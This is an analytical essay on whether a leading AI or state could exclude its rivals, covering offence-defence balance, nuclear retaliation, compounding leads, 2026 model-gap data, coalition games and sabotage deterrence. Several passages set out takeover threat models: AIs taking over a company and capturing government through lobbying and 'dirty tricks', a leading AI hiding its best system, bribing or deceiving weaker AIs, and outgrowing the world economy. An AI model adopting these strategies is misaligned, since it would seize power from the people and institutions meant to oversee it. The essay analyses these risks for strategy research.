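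The last point is a general problem for defenders, because a leader could choose where to attack. Suppose it prepares a cyberattack, a biological attack on the people who run the laggard's data centres, and a physical attack on its power supply. If each has an independent 34% chance of being ready before the defence against it, there is a 71% chance that at least one will be.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) is pessimistic about relying on defence for this reason. It argues that defensive technology would have to work in every relevant domain, and that some future technologies may be much easier to use as weapons than to defend against. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study suggesting that attackers already have the advantage in biology and that AI may increase it. A laggard would be exposed to biological attacks as long as it depended on human staff.

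No single verdict on the offence-defence balance settles how large a head start exclusion takes. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) points out that the term can refer to how much each side spends, how much damage attacks do or how tempting it is to attack, among other things. A criminal who steals a million dollars from a bank has made a successful attack, but has not come close to putting the bank out of business. Excluding a rival AI is much harder than most of what people count as successful attacks, so evidence that AI helps criminals is weaker support for exclusion than it first appears.

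### Nuclear retaliation

A lagging rival backed by a nuclear-armed state has some protection however slowly it advances, unless the leader can disarm that state, as Pimpale warns it might. Katzke and Futerman (2024) add in *The Manhattan Trap* that superintelligence would give a state a decisive advantage only if it increased military power very suddenly, since rivals could keep pace with gradual gains.

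Ordinary defence lowers the chance that an attack succeeds, but retaliation can make even a successful attack a bad idea, because a state can still launch its missiles after its AI is gone. In the earlier example, the leader valued victory at 100 and leaving the laggard alone at 60. If retaliation reduced the value of victory to 50, the leader would not attack even if it were certain to win.

The leader could try to destroy the missiles first. If it had an independent 95% chance of finding and sinking each of ten missile submarines, it would have only a 60% chance of sinking all ten. But if it invented a sensor that could see through the ocean, the chances would not be independent, because all ten submarines might become visible on the same day.

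A superintelligence could also try to shoot down a retaliating state's missiles. Garfinkel and Dafoe use a simple model of missile attacks on a warship in which more investment on both sides helps the attacker. The same arithmetic applies here, with the retaliating state as the attacker. If each missile faces one interceptor with an 80% chance of destroying it, about two missiles out of ten get through, or about twenty out of a hundred. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang note in *Superintelligence Strategy* that the United States spent heavily on missile defence in the Cold War without building an impenetrable shield. A superintelligence might do much better, but if a hundred missiles were fired, even 99% accuracy would let about one through on average.

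All this protects the laggard much better against open war than against quiet sabotage. A government is unlikely to start a nuclear war because a training run failed, especially if it can't tell whether a rival caused the failure. A leader that could cripple the laggard through small, deniable steps might exclude it without giving its government a reason to launch a nuclear attack.

The laggard's government could also attack first because it feared the leader's project. Katzke and Futerman think it might strike the data centres and chip factories before the project was complete, with cyberattacks, conventional weapons or possibly even small nuclear weapons, hoping to keep the war limited.

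The Lag-Attack-Defense model leaves out government intervention during takeoff, because nobody in it can attack until an AI finishes takeoff. Takeoff time no longer cancels out once governments can intervene. They would have two years to notice and respond to a two-year takeoff, but a two-week takeoff may be over before they agree on what is happening.

Katzke and Futerman see three situations in which a state could race without much risk of a rival attacking it. Its rivals might not understand what is at stake, the project might stay secret, or the rivals might believe they could still win, which is most likely when the race is close. A long, visible lead therefore makes it easier for the leader to exclude the laggard, but it also gives the laggard's government the strongest reason to attack before the leader is ready.

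## Whether a lead grows or shrinks

In the Lag-Attack-Defense model, the lag is constant, but a real lead can grow or shrink while the leader prepares. If the leader is six months ahead today but needs two years to get ready, its success depends on how far ahead it will be in two years.

Whether a lead grows or shrinks depends partly on how it is measured. A lead can grow in capability while staying the same in time, and Daniel Kokotajlo, *AI 2027*'s first author, once made an argument that relied on confusing the two.

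### Thirty years ahead

Kokotajlo's 2019 essay for AI Impacts starts from military history. Iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, and newer ships made those steamships obsolete about a decade later. Kokotajlo thought the Germany of 1939 could have wreaked havoc on the whole world of 1910. He also thought the strongest state could, several times in the past 300 years, have conquered the world of thirty years earlier. If so, a country thirty years ahead of everyone else would have had a decisive strategic advantage, but no country ever got that far ahead.

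He then supposed that AI would make progress 10 to 100 times faster than in the Industrial Revolution. Thirty years of progress would then take between just under four months and three years. Technology companies are quite often that far ahead of their competitors. Kokotajlo concluded that even if progress was gradual and spread over many projects, there was at least a 30% chance that one project could dominate the rest.

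The lead would have to last. Kokotajlo didn't expect leaks and spying to become 10 to 100 times faster, because the same kinds of people would still work in the same kinds of institutions. The Soviet Union had spies inside the American bomb project and still needed four more years to build its own bomb. Britain failed to keep its early industrial machines from spreading abroad, but secrets leak much more easily from a whole economy than from one AI project. Investors also let AI companies operate for years without a profit, so the leader wouldn't have to sell its best ideas.

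Kokotajlo says he isn't a historian, and nobody can test how Germany would have done against the armies of 1910. But the mistake he later found was in a different part of the argument.

### A lead in ideas and a lead in time

In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (DSA stands for decisive strategic advantage), Kokotajlo explains the mistake with a simple model. Several projects discover ideas, and each can either hoard an idea or share it with everyone. The more ideas a project can use, the faster it discovers new ones.

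Suppose every project hoards everything. The leader has more ideas, so it makes discoveries faster and its lead in ideas grows, but its lead in time doesn't. Kokotajlo compares the projects to two identical cars accelerating up a ramp onto a motorway, one three seconds behind the other. If both accelerate at 3 metres per second squared, the front car is 22.5 metres ahead after four seconds and 76.5 metres ahead after ten. The rear car still passes every lamp post three seconds after the front one.

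Now suppose that 90% of the leader's new ideas come from public discoveries that the laggard can use too. Kokotajlo compares these discoveries to a strong wind that pushes both cars. The distance between them still grows a little, but the wind carries the second car across that distance in less and less time.

Suppose, for example, that the leader has 30 secret ideas and public research gives every project 10 new ideas a year. The laggard needs three years to gain as many ideas as the leader has now. If AI speeds up public research to 100 ideas a year, the laggard needs less than four months. To stay three years ahead, the leader would need 300 secret ideas.

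Kokotajlo had assumed that a project three years ahead at the start could easily stay three years ahead while everything sped up. He now thinks keeping that lead would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a thirty-year lead in the twentieth century.

A reader asked Kokotajlo whether the lead in ideas might matter more than the lead in time. If 30 secret ideas are enough to win, they may still be enough when the laggard is only four months behind, provided the leader can use them within those four months. Kokotajlo replied, "Maybe." But in his original argument, dominating took 30 years' worth of progress. These 30 ideas are only three years' worth at the old pace, and they don't become more powerful because everyone is progressing faster.

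Kokotajlo still thinks one project could gain a decisive advantage if progress is concentrated enough. He guesses that 30% of the strategically relevant research would probably be enough for a single company at the start of a takeoff lasting several years. He imagines the company, or the AIs that had already taken it over, gaining control of the government through lobbying, activism and perhaps some dirty tricks, rather than by fighting the American army.

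### When larger economies grow faster

A leader might also outgrow its rivals without attacking or deceiving anyone. Tom Davidson explores this possibility in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an essay he describes as speculative.

Modern economies have grown roughly exponentially. If two of them grow by the same percentage each year, the ratio between their sizes stays the same. Davidson expects this to change once AI and robots can do all kinds of work. A country could then spend its output on more AI and robots, which would produce more output to spend the same way, so its growth rate would rise as it grew. He notes that most economists don't expect AI to speed up growth much.

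Davidson illustrates the idea with this formula for an economy's size at time t:

Y(t) = Y0 / (1 − kY0t)

Y0 is the starting size, and k sets how much size speeds up growth. At every moment the growth rate is k times the current size, so an economy that is twice as large grows by twice the percentage. With k at 0.1 and starting sizes of 2 and 1, the two economies develop like this:

| Time | Leader's size | Laggard's size | Leader ÷ laggard |
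|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 3.3 | 1.25 | 2.7 |
| 4 | 10 | 1.67 | 6 |
| 4.9 | 100 | 1.96 | 51 |

The leader starts out twice as large as the laggard and ends up 51 times as large. But the laggard is always exactly 5 units of time behind. It reaches the leader's starting size of 2 at time 5, and from then on it repeats the leader's growth. Kokotajlo and Davidson can therefore both be right, because a lead can grow greatly in resources while staying the same in time.

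The formula makes the leader infinitely large at time 5, so something has to stop its growth before then. If neither economy can grow beyond 100, the leader reaches that limit at time 4.9 and the laggard catches up at time 9.9. The leader's huge advantage is therefore temporary, unless the leader uses it before the laggard catches up.

A smaller initial gap also leads to a much smaller gap later. If the laggard starts at 1.9 instead of 1, it is only about a quarter of a unit of time behind, and at time 4.9 the leader is less than four times as large as the laggard.

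### Trade and copying

The formula leaves out trade between countries. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output. If it stopped trading, other countries could still trade with one another, and their larger combined economy would outgrow it. So a country needs more than half of world output to outgrow everyone else in this way.

Davidson thinks the country leading in AI could plausibly come to produce more than half of world output. Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and he calculates that a similar rise would take the United States to about 70%. This works only if the eightfold rise applies to the ratio of American output to everyone else's, which would go from 1:3 to 8:3, because the United States already produces about a quarter of world output and its share cannot rise eightfold. A group of countries could also pass half together, and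 the United States and its allies already have.

But no country makes everything it needs. Advanced chips depend on machines from the Dutch company ASML, and a country that stopped trading would have to rediscover ASML's know-how. Davidson supposes that a sudden break might cut every country's output by two-thirds. The leader would still produce more than half of the world's remaining output, and if its economy doubled every year or even every week, it would soon recover. It could also withdraw from trade gradually, or threaten to withdraw in order to get better terms.

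A leader with brilliant chip designs and no way to make chips could suffer much more than the countries that own the factories. It might try to steal ASML's methods or hire its staff, but some of those methods are on computers with no internet connection or in people's heads. ASML has also spent many years buying equipment from its suppliers, and even a superintelligence might need months to replace that equipment.

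Davidson is more worried about copying. In the twentieth century, Japan and China grew much faster than the United States partly because they could adopt technology that already existed. AI may be just as easy to copy. Davidson thinks OpenAI made its first reasoning model, o1, much easier for others to copy simply by announcing it and publishing a graph of its performance. Customers can also train their own models on a leader's outputs, and anyone who buys a robot can take it apart.

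He expects much of the new technology to be made abroad in any case, since most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States. If an American AI designs a better robot, the most profitable option may be to have the AI tell German workers how to build it with the machines they already have. The first robots able to build more robots, and their successors, could then be in Germany. A ban on foreign sales might prevent this, but it would deprive American AI companies of much of their revenue and could drive their customers to Chinese competitors.

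Davidson concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the rest of the world, but only if it worked hard to stop its technology from spreading. He thinks the most likely way is for the United States and its allies to extend their controls on chip exports until they outgrow authoritarian countries, assuming they trust one another not to split again afterwards.

A single AI would find this easier than a democracy. American companies want to sell abroad, and many American voters would object to impoverishing friendly countries. An AI whose copies all shared one goal would have neither problem. It could also sell products that its customers couldn't understand, or that would be obsolete by the time customers had copied them. This would work less well against a laggard nearly as capable as the AI, which could soon figure out how the products worked.

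Even an enormous economy doesn't guarantee domination. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's and 1,000 times the size of North Korea's, but both have nuclear weapons, and the United States can't simply tell them what to do. A leader that outgrew everyone would still have to turn its wealth into a way to disarm its rivals.

### Could one company do it?

Davidson also asks whether a single AI company could outgrow the rest of the world. It would first need a monopoly on the best AI, which it might get by automating its research before anyone else and then buying most of the chips. That monopoly would give it nearly all the world's high-quality mental labour, but it would still need factories, machines and robots.

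Davidson estimates that the rest of the world has about $400 trillion of productive physical capital. He generously supposes that the company starts with $1 trillion and has nine months before a competitor catches up. If its capital doubles every month, it ends up with

$1 trillion × 2⁹ = $512 trillion

which is more than everyone else has.

Davidson originally expected that, soon after AI reached human level, machines and robots would take about a year to double. At that rate, $1 trillion would grow to only about $1.7 trillion in nine months. He later decided that the company would have far better AI by the time the race began, which makes monthly doubling more plausible. But he still thinks a company is unlikely to outgrow the world.

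The result depends heavily on the company's starting capital and how much time it has. If it starts with $250 billion and doubles its capital every month, it has $16 trillion after six months, or 4% of the $400 trillion everyone else has. To match everyone else in that time, it would have to double its capital about every 17 days. Its government would also notice a private company building more industry than most countries have, and would have obvious reasons to step in.

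### How fast capability has to double

A short lead in time becomes a large lead in capability only if capability doubles in much less time than the lead lasts. When both AIs improve exponentially, the leader is

2^(lead ÷ doubling time)

times as capable as the laggard. A leader that is three months ahead is 8 times as capable if capability doubles every month, and about 8,000 times as capable if it doubles every week.

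AI research is nowhere near doubling every week. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures the length of the tasks an AI can reliably complete on its own, based on how long they take a person. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, from June 2026, reports that this length has been doubling about every four months, where it used to double every seven. At that pace, a leader three months ahead can handle tasks about 1.7 times as long as the laggard can. That is a useful advantage for a company, though it doesn't seem like enough to take over the world. But task length is only one measure of capability, and a small difference in it could matter a great deal if it let only the leader design a new weapon.

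Doubling times could get much shorter once AIs do the research, or they could get longer, because each improvement may be harder to find than the last. Suppose the pace of improvement rises only with the square root of capability. For example, let one AI's capability at time t be (2 + t)² and another's be (1 + t)². The leader starts out four times as capable as the laggard, but eight units of time later it is only 1.23 times as capable (100 to 81). The laggard stays one unit of time behind throughout, just as Davidson's laggard stayed five behind, but here the leader's relative advantage shrinks toward zero.

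Some evidence points to diminishing returns like these. Developers have to multiply a model's training resources each time they want to reduce its prediction errors by the same amount. Algorithms have also improved at a fairly steady rate while the field has grown very quickly, which suggests that each improvement takes more work. Even a brilliant AI has to wait for chips and power stations, which take months or years to build.

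This evidence comes from human companies that train a new model every few months. An AI that learned from experience as people do, without retraining from scratch, could improve much faster. It could also rewrite the ordinary software around its neural network in minutes. Nobody knows how far such improvements could go before the AI needed a new network or more chips.

### Space

On Earth, a laggard that follows the same path as the leader eventually catches up, because the leader runs into physical limits first. Expanding into space could prevent this. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches Earth, and nobody has claimed the rest. Davidson points out that a country could use a temporary lead to take control of the solar system's resources and stay ahead for good.

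In the example with the two economies, the leader is 51 times as large at time 4.9, and the laggard catches up at time 9.9. If the leader claims the sun's energy between those times, the laggard can copy all of the leader's technology and still have almost no energy to run it. Even if the two sides split the energy in proportion to their sizes at time 4.9, the leader gets 98%.

Davidson is unsure whether a smaller lead would grow in the same way. A country with 60% of world output might be able to take 90% of the solar system by moving first. But other countries might guess that it would then dominate them, and use their 40% to insist on a fair share. In that case, expanding into space would make the existing shares permanent without making them more unequal.

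The leader also has to claim territory before the laggard can. If it takes ten years to build a large industry in space and the laggard is six months behind, both will be claiming territory for most of the same period. A six-month lead would be decisive only if the leader could claim most of what mattered in that time, or could stop the laggard from launching anything.

Distance may help whoever settles a region first, because a defender with a long time to prepare would probably have the advantage over an attacker arriving from far away. This would protect the leader's gains, but it would also protect a laggard that managed to send out a few self-copying probes.

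### How large the leads are in 2026

The leading AI developers are very close in capability. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into a single capabilities index. In its data from May 2026, OpenAI's best model scored about 159, Google DeepMind's 157, Anthropic's 156 and Meta's 155. The uncertainty range for each score was more than ten points wide, so it wasn't clear who was ahead.

The race was about as close in October. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) lists scores from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, from three American companies, all scored 53. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 55, and only Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 did better, with 58.

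Kimi didn't stay that close for long. By 4 December, it was 11 or 12 points behind the top models on the firm's index, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). Part of this change may come from the index itself, whose tests change from one version to the next.

Open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights so that anyone can download and run them, are a good indication of how quickly capabilities spread. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares them with closed models on a scale designed to stay the same over time. On 3 December, the open-weight model Kimi had the score that the best closed model had reached 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

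Other estimates are mostly between three and ten months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects several of them, and AI Security Institute's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) gives the British government's estimates for hacking skills:

| Estimate by | Skills | Period | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General | October 2025 | About 3 months |
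| Epoch AI | General | January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| Raschka | General | December 2026 | About 3 months |
| AI Security Institute | Hacking | Most of 2025 | 6–10 months |
| AI Security Institute | Hacking | July 2026 | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI | Hacking | October 2026 | 6–7 months |

These figures show no clear trend towards longer or shorter lags. The Institute also tested hacking in three new simulated networks and found that Kimi performs about as well as Claude Mythos 5, a closed model from June 2026. Moonshot released Kimi's weights in November, so the lag here is about five months.

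The measured lag also depends on the choice of test. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds that open models lag by four to six months on public ones but eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions developers can't see. The longer lag is probably closer to the truth, because developers can tune their models to questions they know.

All these lags measure how long ago the leaders had the laggard's present score, not how long the laggard will take to reach the leaders' present score. A lag measured this way grows by a day every day until the laggard releases something better. Kimi was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on 4 November, and Raschka's figure rose to 93 only because 29 days passed.

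A short lag can also hide a large gap in capability. In June 2026, *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found that the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 matched the score of a closed model released only 3.4 months earlier. GLM-5.2 scored 51, but the best closed model by then scored 60, so the closed models had improved by nine points in little more than three months.

Comparisons between countries show a similar pattern. Bloomberg Intelligence found that the best Chinese models were 6% behind the best American ones in June 2026, down from an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year (*China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*, 2026). That was the smallest gap on record, but it came just after strong Chinese releases, when the gap is naturally narrowest.

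Public scores don't cover models that developers keep to themselves. A company with a much better model in its own data centres would look, from outside, like one more competitor in a close race. So the figures suggest that no developer leads by more than a few months in the models it sells, but they are weaker evidence about unreleased models.

### AI doing AI research

Those who expect leads to grow mostly expect this to happen when AI takes over AI research. That process is well under way in 2026, at least at some companies. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers report how much of their research AI performs. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reports that, according to Anthropic, its model Claude led 26% of the work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. The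 figure relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and people still supervise the work.

If AI instantly did the 26% of the work it leads, and the rest took as long as before, research would go about 1.35 times as fast. This fits what Anthropic reported that month. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), the company said AI made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast.

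Google DeepMind's statements have been less consistent. In October 2026 it reported that AI wrote most of its production code but that its progress had not sped up significantly. It said people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. In late November its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's growing capabilities (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). He may have been using the term loosely for any help that AI gives researchers, or the speed-up may have become noticeable between the two statements.

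Faster research can leave the leader's lead in time unchanged. This happens if the laggard's own AI will speed up the laggard's research just as much when it reaches the same level, as with Kokotajlo's identical cars. The lead grows if the leader has something the laggard still won't have at that point, such as more chips. It shrinks if the laggard has help the leader never had, such as published results or a better model to learn from.

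### Chips and copying

The leaders have more chips. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). The essay concludes that developers with a tenth of the computing power probably can't fully make up for the shortfall.

Laggards can copy the leaders' ideas, sometimes quickly. Several developers built reasoning models within months of o1. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. But leaders can copy too, especially from open-weight models. And even a laggard that knows what to do may need three months to train a new model, while the leader keeps improving.

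Laggards gain more than the leader from distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one. Anthropic has accused three Chinese developers of doing this with Claude, and Epoch AI says MiniMax may have collected about 100 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) this way. A developer can distil the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 with around 4 billion tokens.

Epoch AI's rough guess is that distillation is equivalent to multiplying a laggard's computing power several times, but not by ten. If it were equivalent to quadrupling it, for example, a tenfold disadvantage would effectively shrink to two and a half. But distilled models perform much worse than the original when they are much smaller. DeepSeek-R1 scored 80% on a difficult mathematics competition. A distilled model with about a fifth as many parameters as DeepSeek-R1 uses for each token scored about 56%, and one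 with a twenty-fifth as many scored 29%.

Governments can also lengthen the lag by restricting chips. American export controls stop Chinese developers from buying the same hardware as the leaders, which makes it harder to follow the same path a few months later. In April 2026, Epoch AI thought the gap between the two countries was unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years, and quoted Tang Jie, the head of Zhipu AI, as saying it may be widening. In late November, Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that export controls and a crackdown on distillation could leave Chinese models up to nine months behind.

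Chinese developers can still smuggle chips or rent them abroad, and China may eventually make enough good chips of its own. Export controls therefore seem more likely to add months to the lag than to make it permanent. But a few extra months could matter a lot if AI was taking over the research at the time, because a developer with ten times the chips could run many more AI researchers.

The leaders could also stop selling their best models. They would lose revenue, and competitors might win their customers. But rivals couldn't distil a model they couldn't use, and they would no longer know how far behind they were.

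## Whether weaker AIs would unite against the leader

A leader that can defeat any one of its rivals may still lose to several at once. The rivals can foresee this, so they have a reason to unite while they are still stronger together than the leader. If they usually managed to, a lead big enough to beat the closest rival would not be big enough to shut out all of them.

Multiplayer strategy games such as Civilization show how weaker rivals can unite against a leader. A larger empire does more research and raises bigger armies, which it uses to take more land. Against the computer, a good player who gets ahead usually keeps growing until victory is almost certain. Human opponents are harder to beat because they anticipate this and join forces against whoever is in front. Long games often settle into two alliances of roughly equal strength.

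But games make alliances easy. Players can talk to one another instantly and without using up resources, and most of them care only about relative power. A real AI that has fallen behind might care more about how much it has than about whether another has more, and it might then accept a good offer from the leader.

### Three unequal AIs

Suppose the leader, A, has 45% of the world's strength and two weaker AIs, B and C, have 30% and 25%. Suppose also that the stronger side always wins and takes everything the loser had. A can beat B or C separately, but together they have 55% and can beat A.

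B and C have different interests once they are winning. If they destroyed A and divided its 45% in proportion to their own strengths, B would have about 55% and C about 45%, so B could destroy C. C is safe only while A is strong enough to hold B back, so C should help contain A but not destroy it. Neither B nor C should help A destroy the other, because A would then be unbeatable, so all three survive if they all understand these incentives.

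Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin (2006) reach a more general version of this result in *Coalition Formation in Political Games*. They find that under majority rule, coalitions of three can hold together, but coalitions of two almost never can, because the stronger member can get rid of the weaker one.

A can still try to win over one of the laggards with a share of the other's points. If A offered C 10 of B's 30 points for standing aside, C would end up with 35 points and A with 65. C would have more than before but be at A's mercy. To match A, C would need 25 of B's points, leaving only 5 for A. A far-sighted C should refuse anything less unless it trusts A or can defend itself with less than half of the total strength. If 40% were enough for a secure defence, C would need only 15 of B's points and A could keep the other 15. Good defences can therefore make it easier for the leader to break up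 a coalition.

In practice, C would have to weigh the risk that joining B fails against the risk that A breaks its word. If joining B costs C 2 points and gives it an 80% chance of holding off A, joining is worth 0.8 × 25 − 2, or 18 points. Taking the bribe is worth 35 points multiplied by the chance that A keeps its word, so C should take it if it thinks that chance is above 51%. Without a bribe, C would stand aside only if it was at least 72% sure that A would leave it alone.

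Resources also add up better than capability does. Two AIs that can't invent a weapon separately may not be able to invent it together, just as ten average chess players rarely beat a grandmaster. B and C could run the better of their two AIs on all their chips, but if that AI were B's, C would have a potential enemy running in its own data centres.

### When states have united

Balance-of-power theory predicts that states will usually behave as B and C should. Hui sets out the theory in *Toward a Dynamic Theory of International Politics* (2004) before criticising it. The political scientist Kenneth Waltz argued that, in a world with no government above states, the instinct for survival pushes them towards a balance. Jack Levy wrote that balancing "almost always works successfully to avoid hegemony".

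*Walt* (2008), a blogger's reading notes, quotes Stephen Walt's 1985 explanation of why states unite against a dominant power. Allying with that power "means placing one's trust in its continued benevolence", so it is safer to join states that can't easily dominate you. Wikisum's *Walt*, a summary of his later work, adds that alliances against a dominant power are naturally credible because each member joins to defend itself. A strong state that wants followers has to prove that it won't turn on them. But a weak state may join the stronger side anyway if it can't find other allies or if war has already started.

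*Two's Company, Three's a Crowd* examines three historical systems with three great powers each, one in the eastern Mediterranean and two in East Asia. The two weaker powers usually allied against the strongest, which supports the example with A, B and C. But the article also argues that three-power systems are more warlike than systems with two great powers or many. When one power suddenly declined, each of the other two had a strong incentive to prey on it before the other did.

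Whether states unite against the strongest one also seems to depend on what it wants. In *Balancing on Land and at Sea*, Levy and Thompson (2010) studied five centuries of alliances. They found that states often formed coalitions against the strongest state in Europe, but much less often against the leading sea power. More and larger alliances formed with the sea power than against it. Levy and Thompson's explanation is that sea powers care more about access to markets than about taking territory from other great powers. They do not find it puzzling that no coalition formed against the United States after the Cold War.

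A leading AI could benefit from the same pattern. If it sold useful services and left everyone else's data centres alone, its rivals might prefer to trade with it, and might notice too late that it no longer needed customers.

### How Qin broke up the coalitions

The Chinese state of Qin conquered all its rivals by 221 BC, although balancing had worked in China for about three centuries. An alliance led by Qi stopped the southern state of Chu in 656 BC, and Jin stopped it again in 632 BC. Qin began to grow stronger after reforms in 356 BC. Hui counts 51 wars involving great powers that Qin started between then and 221 BC, and alliances responded to only eight of them. Qin defeated or dissolved five of those alliances, and the other three beat Qin but didn't stop its rise.

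Qin's neighbours didn't see the danger in time. For decades Qi looked more threatening, and Qin encouraged the others to unite against it. After an alliance crushed Qi in 284 BC, Qin was clearly the main threat, but by then the other states were much weaker. Weaker AIs could make the same mistake if each worried mostly about its closest competitor, or if the leader kept its best system secret. They might have very little time to correct it. If A doubled its strength every month while B and C doubled theirs every two months, A would be stronger than both together in under three weeks.

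The six states also fought one another in more than a quarter of the great-power wars of the period. "Even blood brothers fight over money," Qin's strategist Zhang Yi told his king. AIs that could read each other's code might trust each other more than these states did. But reading code would also help the leader convince a laggard that its bribe was genuine.

Bribery worked even though Qin's offers were not genuine. In 312 BC, Qi and Chu were allied and each was stronger than Qin. Qin offered the king of Chu 600 li of land (a li is about half a kilometre) to break the alliance. The king agreed but received only 6 li. In anger, he attacked Qin twice without help from Qi, and lost 600 li and two cities. In 247 BC, an alliance under a general from Wei defeated Qin. Qin then bribed officials in Wei to spread a rumour that the general wanted the throne. The king of Wei dismissed him, and the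 alliance broke up.

Finally, Qin often attacked states while they were fighting someone else. In the example, A could use its 45% to defeat C before B could help, and would then have 70% against B's 30%. If an attack takes hours, B and C have to negotiate their alliance before it starts. They have to agree on how to recognise an attack and what each will do, and they need a way to communicate that A can't block.

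A coalition therefore needs early warning, mutual trust, members that refuse bribes, and enough time to combine. With more laggards, it could survive a few defections. If ten laggards had 6% each and the leader had 40%, any seven of them together would outweigh it. If each independently had an 80% chance of joining, at least seven would join 88% of the time. B and C, who both have to join, would form a coalition only 64% of the time. But each of the ten can also hope that enough of the others will join without it. If this lowered each one's chance of joining to 70%, the coalition would form only 65% of the time.

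Qin is one case, and Europe avoided domination over the period Hui compares with it. Hui points out that conquest also gets harder as conquerors fight further from home and govern more hostile people. Qin overcame this with better administration and by taking territory piece by piece. An AI leader that could govern through loyal copies of itself might overcome it more easily than Qin did.

### Would the winners turn on one another?

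A coalition that excluded everyone else could then split, and one part could exclude the other. In the Forethought essay on outgrowing the world, Davidson gives an economic version of Bostrom's example of a hundred people who could keep excluding one another. If all 100 have equal shares of the economy, 51 can form a trading bloc and outgrow the other 49. Then 26 of the 51 can outgrow the other 25, and so on. Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin quote an older version from Gordon Tullock, in which a junta gradually excludes its members until only one man remains.

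If the splitting continued, groups of 14, 8, 5, 3 and 2 would follow. A member of the original 51 would have only about a 4% chance of being in the last pair. People who mainly want to survive should therefore refuse to start, if enough others refuse too. An AI that values every extra unit of resources equally has less reason to refuse, because the 51 own everything between them and each gets about 2% on average instead of 1%, however many rounds follow.

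The process might also stop early. A group of three nearly equal members can be stable, as with A, B and C, because any two that excluded the third would be left as an unstable pair. A group of four isn't stable, since three members can exclude the fourth and remain stable themselves. By the same reasoning, groups of 7, 15, 31 and 63 are stable and the sizes in between are not. So 63 of the 100 could exclude the other 37 and then stay together. This assumes that everyone thinks that far ahead and puts survival first, and even then the fear of further splits protects only those 63.

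Davidson gives four reasons why this fear might not prevent exclusion at all:

- The members may accept the risk, as people do when they stage a coup.
- They may share an ideology, such as democracy, that no smaller group among them could use to justify another split.
- AI may let them make binding promises not to split.
- The bloc may be a single country, whose government can stop half of its economy from breaking away.

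He finds shared ideology and government power the most convincing. A leader whose copies all share one goal would resemble such a country but have even less reason to split, while a coalition of laggards with different goals would resemble the 51. The prospect of further splits is therefore more likely to keep the laggards from uniting than to keep the leader from excluding them.

### Sabotage instead of an alliance

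Rivals too weak to defeat the leader, even together, could still sabotage something it needs. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang make this argument about states. They expect any state that seems close to dominating the world through AI to face sabotage before it gets there, because its rivals' survival would be at risk whether it kept control of its AI or lost it. They call the resulting standoff mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

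A rival could start with spying, then bribe insiders to tamper with training data or secretly make a training run go badly. If that failed, it could openly attack a data centre's cooling or power supply, then bomb the data centre or threaten targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think the leader can't easily prevent this. Building data centres underground would take three to five times as long and could raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and a rival could sabotage the project during construction.

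One determined rival is enough for this standoff, so it doesn't need an alliance or a treaty. If four rivals each had an independent 30% chance of acting, the chance that at least one did would be 76%. The leader would have to satisfy or disarm all of them, whereas against B and C it needed to satisfy only one.

The threat has to come before the leader succeeds. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) compares the race with a nuclear standoff. Let π be the chance that a first strike prevents retaliation, D the damage if it doesn't, and I the cost of trying. A first strike is worthwhile only if the prize is worth more than

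(I + (1 − π) × D) / π

If I is 1 and D is 100, the prize must be worth more than 102 when π is 50%, and more than 910 when π is 10%. The paper argues that nothing similar protects the laggard in an AI race, because a leader that succeeds will dominate the laggard completely and leave it no way to retaliate. Assuming complete domination is strong, since an early superintelligence might not be able to stop nuclear missiles. But if the laggard believes it will be dominated, it has a reason to act early.

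### Would states really do it?

Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, breaks the argument into three claims, with China as the laggard and the United States as the leader. He gives a 70% chance that China will expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If so, he gives a 60% chance that China will delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage or attacks, and then a 60% chance that the United States will back down. Together these give

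0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 25%

These are one researcher's judgements, and small changes matter. If all three were 80%, the result would be 51%.

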